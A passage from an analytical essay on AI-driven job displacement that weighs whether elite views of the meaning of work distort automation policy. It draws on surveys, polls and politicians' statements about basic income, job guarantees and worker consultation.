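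Consulting workers could help because managers often don't know which tasks their staff value. Nikolova and colleagues recommend involving works councils and unions when employers introduce new technology. Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025) reports a link between consultation and satisfaction, but employers who consult their staff probably treat them well in other ways too.

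Gallup, which followed the same American workers over time, provides better evidence that management matters. Better management was associated with a drop of 6.8 percentage points in the share who thought AI was likely to eliminate their job, a large difference given that about 19% of all workers thought so in early 2026. Management made little difference among people who rarely used AI, however, and a good manager may reassure workers whose jobs really are at risk.

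Consultation would work better if it continued after the technology arrived. Workers can't easily predict which tasks they will miss, and the people who copied AI drafts enjoyed the work more at first. A works council that approves a tool in January could ask staff in June whether the work still feels like theirs, and have the power to change how they use the tool.

Governments could also try to influence which AI tools companies develop. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey, and 41% of the matches were to tasks workers were not keen to automate. Start-ups were about as common for unwelcome as for welcome automation, so they seem to have paid little attention to what workers wanted. This is unsurprising, because employers buy most workplace software and care more about what it saves them than about whether workers want it.

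Public money could shift this balance somewhat. A government that runs hospitals and schools could buy software that reduces paperwork for nurses and teachers, and fund research on tasks that workers want to hand over but AI still does badly. It should also involve workers in the design. In the study by Ranjit and colleagues, developers wanted AI to be polite, while workers wanted it to be straightforward. The gap was about 1.6 points on a five-point scale in the sectors where they clearly disagreed.

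Nobody knows how much meaning AI developers destroy, so a government would have no basis for setting the rate of a tax on that harm, even though Gans's model might seem to justify one similar to a pollution tax. Restricting public demonstrations of what AI can do would be worse, because a translator who doesn't know what machines can do may spend years training for work that is about to disappear.

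## Whether elite views of work distort policy

The claim that elite views of work distort automation policy has three parts: elites experience work differently from most people, they assume that others feel as they do, and governments follow elite views when these conflict with the public's. If any part is false, policy could still be wrong, but for some reason other than elites' attachment to their own work.

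The elites here are economists who study automation, ministers and officials, technology company leaders, and commentators. They disagree about what work is worth to everyone else.

### What economists and technology leaders say

Some of the best-known economists now call work meaningful. Spencer, in *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026), contrasts them with "post-work" writers, who call most work under capitalism meaningless. Among the economists, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson fear that automation will take away people's purpose as well as their wages. They reject a basic income as "defeatist" because they think governments could steer technology toward helping workers instead of replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee also reject it, arguing that people need work to lead a full life. The post-work writers Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want machines to do as much work as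 possible and a basic income to support everyone.

Acemoglu wrote in 2019 that he disliked the prospect of a society in which only a few "enjoy the prestige and challenges of work". Those words describe a professor's job better than a warehouse packer's, which gives some support to the claim that elites overrate work. But Acemoglu and Johnson also cite research, including evidence that people would give up a considerable amount of money to avoid living on transfers. The experiment with Rohingya refugees fits this evidence well, but Jacobs's survey does not, because the typical worker surveyed would leave their job for 80% of their pay.

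Spencer thinks both camps generalize too much. He finds Brynjolfsson and McAfee naive for crediting Amazon warehouse workers with pride in their work without mentioning how employers monitor and deskill them. In Walo's American data, about a third of transport and warehouse workers considered their jobs socially useless. Many of the others may well be proud of their work, but policymakers would be wrong about a lot of people if they assumed every worker was.

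Spencer also distrusts surveys of meaning, since a worker may call a bad job meaningful only because she is comparing it with unemployment. That is a good reason not to judge job quality by such answers. The objection is weaker for AI displacement, because a worker who loses her job may in fact become unemployed.

Technology leaders have talked more about income than about jobs. *AI, universal basic income, and power* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2016 that he was "fairly confident" some version of a national basic income would eventually exist. Elon Musk said the same year that automation would leave people time for "more complex things, more interesting things". By 2024 Musk expected a "universal high income" but thought the hard question would be whether life has meaning if machines can do everything better. His later remark suggests more doubt than his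 earlier one about whether people would easily fill their time.

Not all technology executives favor a basic income. David Heinemeier Hansson, co-owner of the software company 37signals, argues in *Universal Basic Dead End* (2025) that work gives people a purpose and a place in the world. He accuses intellectuals of imagining a society of artists and community volunteers because "that's the utopia that appeals to them".

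### What current proposals assume about work

In March 2026, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, mentioned basic income as part of the solution to job losses from AI. According to osna.fm's *Germany's Digital Minister Warns of AI‑Driven Job Losses*, he added that people also need purposeful activity and can't "simply stay at home watching videos endlessly without going mad". But the unemployed Germans in Chadi and Hetschko's study spent more of their extra time on housework and childcare than on leisure.

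By October, Wildberger had stopped using the term "unconditional basic income", which he considered loaded, though he still wanted to examine the concept. Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* reports that he would tax AI businesses and spend the money on retraining and rebuilding the labor market, so his most definite plan is to get people back into work. He expects AI to create more employment in the long run, but in different jobs.

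A journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz about a basic income at the government's digital summit on November 2. Merz said he had always been rather reserved about the idea and saw its many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that the country would have to think about such matters in the coming years. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026) took his answer as a hint of sympathy, because his party usually says no. Mureithi (2026) somewhat overstates his answer in *AI, the Future of Work*, an article for a network that promotes basic income, by writing that Merz acknowledged the question "deserves serious consideration".

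Mureithi reports that Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs there over 15 years and create a similar number. Germany has roughly 46 million workers, so the losses would be less than 2% of jobs. If Nahles is right, most displaced workers will need help to change jobs, and few will face a life without work. Mureithi's argument for a basic income does not depend on this forecast, because she thinks everyone should share the wealth that AI creates, whether or not they lose a job. Someone could accept this argument and still think work is the best thing in most people's lives.

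In the United States, the polling firm Blue Rose Research has tested a campaign message for Democrats called the American Stability Plan, described in its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). Under the plan, anyone who loses a job to AI would get a new one, with their income protected up to $250,000. The government would also guarantee their family's healthcare, and would protect their home as long as they were willing to work, a condition that reflects the norm that people should work.

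Conservative opponents of a basic income also appeal to purpose. Two staff members of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argue in The Western Journal's *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming* that work provides structure, purpose and dignity, which "no government check can replicate". They propose more apprenticeships, fewer licensing rules and support for small businesses.

| Proposal | Backed by | Assumption about work |
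|---|---|---|
| Technology that assists workers, and more good jobs | Acemoglu and Johnson | People need work for meaning, and governments can preserve enough of it |
| Full automation and a basic income | Srnicek and Williams | Most people would live better without paid work |
| Taxes on AI business to fund retraining, with basic income under review | Wildberger | People need an income and something purposeful to do |
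| A guaranteed job with protected income | Blue Rose Research's campaign message | Displaced workers want another job at their old pay |
| Apprenticeships and deregulation | Heartland Institute staff | Work gives people dignity, and the market will supply enough of it |
| Shorter hours and better jobs | Spencer | Work is good or bad depending on how employers organize it |

Only the post-work writers assume that money alone would be enough. If elites share a bias, these proposals suggest that they overrate work. But people who propose policies may stress the value of work because voters like to hear it.

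### Whether elites experience work differently

Professionals and other workers differ too little in how they view work to support the claim that elite views distort policy. British care workers find their work more meaningful than British managers find theirs, and in Jacobs's survey high earners were about as likely as low earners to refuse every offer to leave work. The clearest difference is that Americans with postgraduate degrees tie their identity more closely to their work than other Americans do, according to Pew.

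However, the professionals in these surveys are mostly people like teachers, accountants and engineers. Cabinet ministers and founders of AI companies are too rare to affect the averages, and their jobs are unusual even among professionals. A founder chooses the goal, hires the colleagues and may be famous for the result. Such people probably value their work more than most, which is consistent with the high scores of Belgian executives in IDEWE's survey.

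Economists may be an exception, since Dur and van Lent found them unusually likely to doubt that their job was useful to society. An economist who had such doubts and assumed that everyone shared them could underrate the meaning of other people's work.

Elites have not always valued work. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, describes courtiers at Versailles who put their energy into rank, gossip and intrigue, and would have thought paid work beneath them. She also draws on Susan Ostrander's study of upper-class women in an American city in the 1980s, only one of whom had a job. They spent much of their time raising money for operas, hospitals and charities. About a third disliked this work but felt obliged to do it, and one of them said her satisfaction came from "that illusion of being useful".

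The people in Collier's third example are more like those elites might misjudge. In 1957 and 1958 the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End. Most of the men had insecure, unskilled or semiskilled jobs, and they worked just enough to support evenings of talk with relatives and childhood friends. They gained status from being good company and loyal to the group rather than from their jobs. A middle-class visitor who pitied them for having no careers would have misunderstood what they wanted.

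These examples show that people can build a life around something other than work, but they don't show that most people today would be happy to. The West Enders did have jobs, and the women's husbands earned or managed the family money. Neighbors who wanted professional careers had already left the West End, and boys who did too well at school risked being bullied. Collier herself considers such close communities narrow and conformist. Someone who lost a job to AI could find company there but miss the freedom to be different.

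### Whether elites project their feelings onto others

Public statements about work are weak evidence that the speakers are projecting their own feelings about work onto others. Projection could lead an economist to say either that cleaners need their jobs or that they would be glad to stop, and she could also have based her view on the research.

Psychology offers two opposite predictions about how elites see other people's work. People sometimes assume others are like them. In YouGov's American poll, for example, workers who thought their own job made no meaningful contribution thought less of other people's jobs too. But people also tend to think others care more about money than they do. The psychologist Chip Heath showed in 1999 that people overrate how much pay matters to others and underrate motives such as learning new things.

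Heath's result supports the claim that elites underrate how much work means to other people, without assuming that they project their own attitudes onto others. A software executive may love his own work and still believe that his cleaners come in only for the money. Reflecting on how much his own job means to him would not correct that mistake, because he does not think the cleaners are like him, so he would need to hear what they value.

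People outside the elite can also have a low opinion of others' motives. *Patterns of Welfare Attitudes in the Australian Population* reports a survey of 3,241 people, about half of whom had received a welfare benefit in the previous five years or had a partner who had. Most respondents thought benefits make people lazy and that most recipients were not trying to find work. The survey had no question about how respondents themselves would behave on benefits, so it can't show that they judged others more harshly than themselves.

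Interviews in *Negotiating precarity*, a Canadian study of young adults in social housing, offer two examples of that comparison. Isla, a working single mother who had grown up in social housing, asked why people would want to work if they were already getting their rent paid and a monthly income. Another resident said he and his girlfriend went against the stereotype of poor people because they had big aspirations. Both described themselves as exceptions. Their answers resemble what Heath found, though two people are weak evidence.

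Hansson's essay shows how hard it is to avoid the same mistakes. He accuses intellectuals of projecting their own tastes, but his own evidence is, as he admits, anecdotes about men he has watched lose their jobs, retire or sell their companies. Men who have sold a company are a poor guide to how a cashier would feel about losing a job. He also thinks some people can invent a purpose for themselves while most need one "prepackaged", so he too assumes that most people differ from the few who can manage without a job.

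Technology leaders could support a basic income for reasons unrelated to how they see work. Bélisle-Pipon argues that supporting it helps them win public acceptance for AI and look benevolent while they keep their wealth and control of the technology. This is plausible, since a company that expects to eliminate jobs benefits if people believe someone will look after them. But a publicly funded job guarantee would serve that purpose too, and a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies would cost their owners a lot. The Heartland Institute's staff also report that Altman gave $14 million of his own money to the OpenResearch trial. The trial's results were not favorable to basic income. Self-interest may explain some of these executives' support, but nobody can measure how much from what they say.

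Researchers could test for projection by asking ministers, economists and technology executives what share of cleaners and drivers would refuse to stop working even for 120% of their pay, and whether they would refuse the same offer themselves. In Jacobs's survey, 17% of manual and service workers refused every offer. An average guess well above that would mean that elites overrate attachment to work, and one well below it would mean that they underrate it. If those who would refuse the offer also gave the highest guesses, that would be evidence of projection. Neither Heath's research nor the studies of welfare attitudes tested automation policymakers in this way, so this part of the claim remains unproven.

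### What the public prefers

Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that they preferred a job guarantee to a basic income. Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters favored jobs, while people who had voted for both Joe Biden and Kamala Harris leaned toward a basic income. Few respondents welcomed the chance to spend their time on whatever interested them. Even among younger people and nonvoters, who liked the idea most, less than 30% saw it as a good thing.

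An international survey by two nonprofits, the Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, had a similar result. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that 52% would prefer a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% one with guaranteed income, a much smaller margin than the headline suggests. The survey covered just over 1,000 people in 60 countries, or about 17 per country, so it can't represent any of them well.

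Polls on one policy at a time give a different impression. The campaign group Data for Progress asked American voters whether they would tax AI companies to fund various programs. The Heartland Institute and Rasmussen Reports asked voters about a tax on technology companies to pay for a basic income. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) covers only a job guarantee.

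| Poll | Type of question | Support for jobs | Support for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Choose one | 54% | 17% |
| Windfall Trust and Collective Intelligence Project | Choose one | 52% | 39% |
| Data for Progress | Rate each | 74% | 59% |
| Heartland and Rasmussen | Basic income only | – | 62% |
| Verasight | Job guarantee only | 65% | – |

Most Americans therefore seem to accept both job creation and a basic income, but to prefer job creation. In the Data for Progress poll, 74% of voters supported job creation and 59% supported a basic income, so at least 33% must have supported both. Even among self-described conservatives, 60% supported a basic income in the Heartland poll, though respondents were told that technology companies would pay for it.

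Support for a basic income or a job guarantee depends heavily on who pays. In an older Gallup poll, 48% of Americans favored a basic income for workers displaced by AI, but only 46% of those supporters, or about 22% of the public, would pay higher personal taxes for it. In Verasight's poll, support for a job guarantee rose from 65% to 75% when the tax fell on incomes above $1 million instead of $200,000. *Are 'red wall' constituencies really opposed to progressive policy?* cites the 2016 European Social Survey, in which 56% supported a basic income, and notes that support falls when researchers mention higher taxes or cuts to existing benefits.

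The widest gap in favor of jobs, 54% to 17%, partly reflects the wording. Blue Rose offered a choice between "good-paying jobs" and money to "meet their basic needs", so the jobs option sounded like more income. If Maria, the invented care worker, expected £30,000 a year from a good-paying job and £12,000 from a payment for basic needs, she would choose the job even if she got nothing from work except the wage.

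*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes Blue Rose for other reasons. It accuses the firm of highlighting alarming results and of showing respondents an advertisement with a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. The criticism of that claim is fair, but the advertisement seems to have been part of separate experiments on how to win votes, so it probably did not affect answers to the question about jobs and income.

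### Why people might prefer a job guarantee

Respondents might prefer guaranteed jobs because they would miss having work, because they believe other people should work, or because they trust a wage more than a government payment. Only the first reason concerns what they would lose to automation.

The work norm probably accounts for some of the preference. In Ramamurti's account, both younger and older Americans favored a job guarantee, while the middle-aged, who are the most likely to have a job and know what it is like, were more evenly split. Many of the older respondents have presumably retired and would never use the guarantee, so their answers seem to be about what other people should do.

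German attitudes to benefits also fit this explanation. In November 2022, just before Germany introduced a more generous unemployment benefit called Bürgergeld, 68% of survey respondents agreed with the Christian Democrats that it gave unemployed people too little incentive to look for work. OSW (2026), a Polish think tank, reports that 58% considered the new benefit a rather bad idea. A basic income would have no work requirement, so the same people would probably like it even less.

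The norm could also reconcile these polls with Jacobs's survey, in which about three-quarters of workers would leave their job in exchange for their full salary or less. A person can want to be free from work herself and still worry about what her neighbors would do with the same freedom, so a vote for guaranteed jobs is poor evidence that the voter would be unhappy without a job.

Distrust may matter as much. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the international survey, told Perrigo that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in an AI economy that provides "a good and stable income". She also offered a different explanation, that the results show how central work is to meaning and purpose. Blue Rose's figures support the point about trust: in March 2026, 56% of Americans distrusted leaders who say AI will create productivity that benefits everyone.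 People who doubt that promise have good reason to prefer a job to a government payment, since a future government could cut the payment and they would have no employer or union to bargain with.

Even if unemployed people want jobs only because society expects them to work, governments can't dismiss that preference as a mistake, because having a job would spare them other people's disapproval, whether or not that disapproval is sensible. This argument is weaker if jobs become permanently scarce, because a government that kept telling people to work would then add to the distress of those who couldn't find jobs.

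A better poll would have people choose between a secure income with a job and the same income without one, first for themselves and then for others. If most chose the job for themselves, the case for a job guarantee would be much stronger. If they chose it only for others, their preference would mainly reflect the norm that people should work.

### Whether governments follow elites against the public

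So far there is little sign that elites have imposed a basic income on a public that wants jobs. Wildberger stopped using the term "basic income" within seven months of endorsing the idea, and Merz mentioned its disadvantages first. Both act as if they know the proposal is politically risky. Austria's government, meanwhile, has set aside money to extend the job guarantee that began in Marienthal.

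In the United States, majorities say they support a job guarantee and a basic income if companies or the rich pay, but the country has neither nationally. Cost and opposition to taxes are more likely reasons than beliefs about the meaning of work. The Heartland Institute's staff do cite purpose when they argue against a basic income that 62% of voters in their own poll supported. But they also object to the taxes and the size of government, and would presumably do so even if they thought work meant nothing to anyone.

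Spencer expects ideas about work to have little influence on policy. He thinks the reforms that Acemoglu and Johnson want will fail because politics protects the power of business over technology, and that post-work ideas are unlikely to have any impact. This gloomy prediction is consistent with what has happened so far. If he is right, elites' financial interests shape policy more than their feelings about their own jobs.

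Elites may have more influence over which policies researchers study. American cities and charities have run more than a hundred trials of cash payments, while the best evidence on guaranteed jobs comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh and one Austrian town. But cash is much easier to test, because a charity can send money to a thousand people without having to find work for them.

Elite views of work may also narrow the choice of policies. Spencer complains that Acemoglu and Johnson want technology to preserve good full-time jobs and never seriously consider using it to shorten the working week. The polls that ask people to choose between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed income also leave out shorter hours. People who enjoy working sixty hours a week may be slow to think of offering others twenty-five, and this seems the most likely way that elites' own experience affects policy. But the evidence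 is thin, because Spencer and the post-work writers are professionals too, and they propose shorter hours.

To test whether elite views of work distort policy, researchers would need to ask elites and the public the same questions about jobs, cash and working hours, then see whose preferences governments follow where the two groups disagree. The polls above cover only the public. AI has also displaced too few workers for governments to have made many of these choices yet, so even a good study would have little to measure before the late 2020s.
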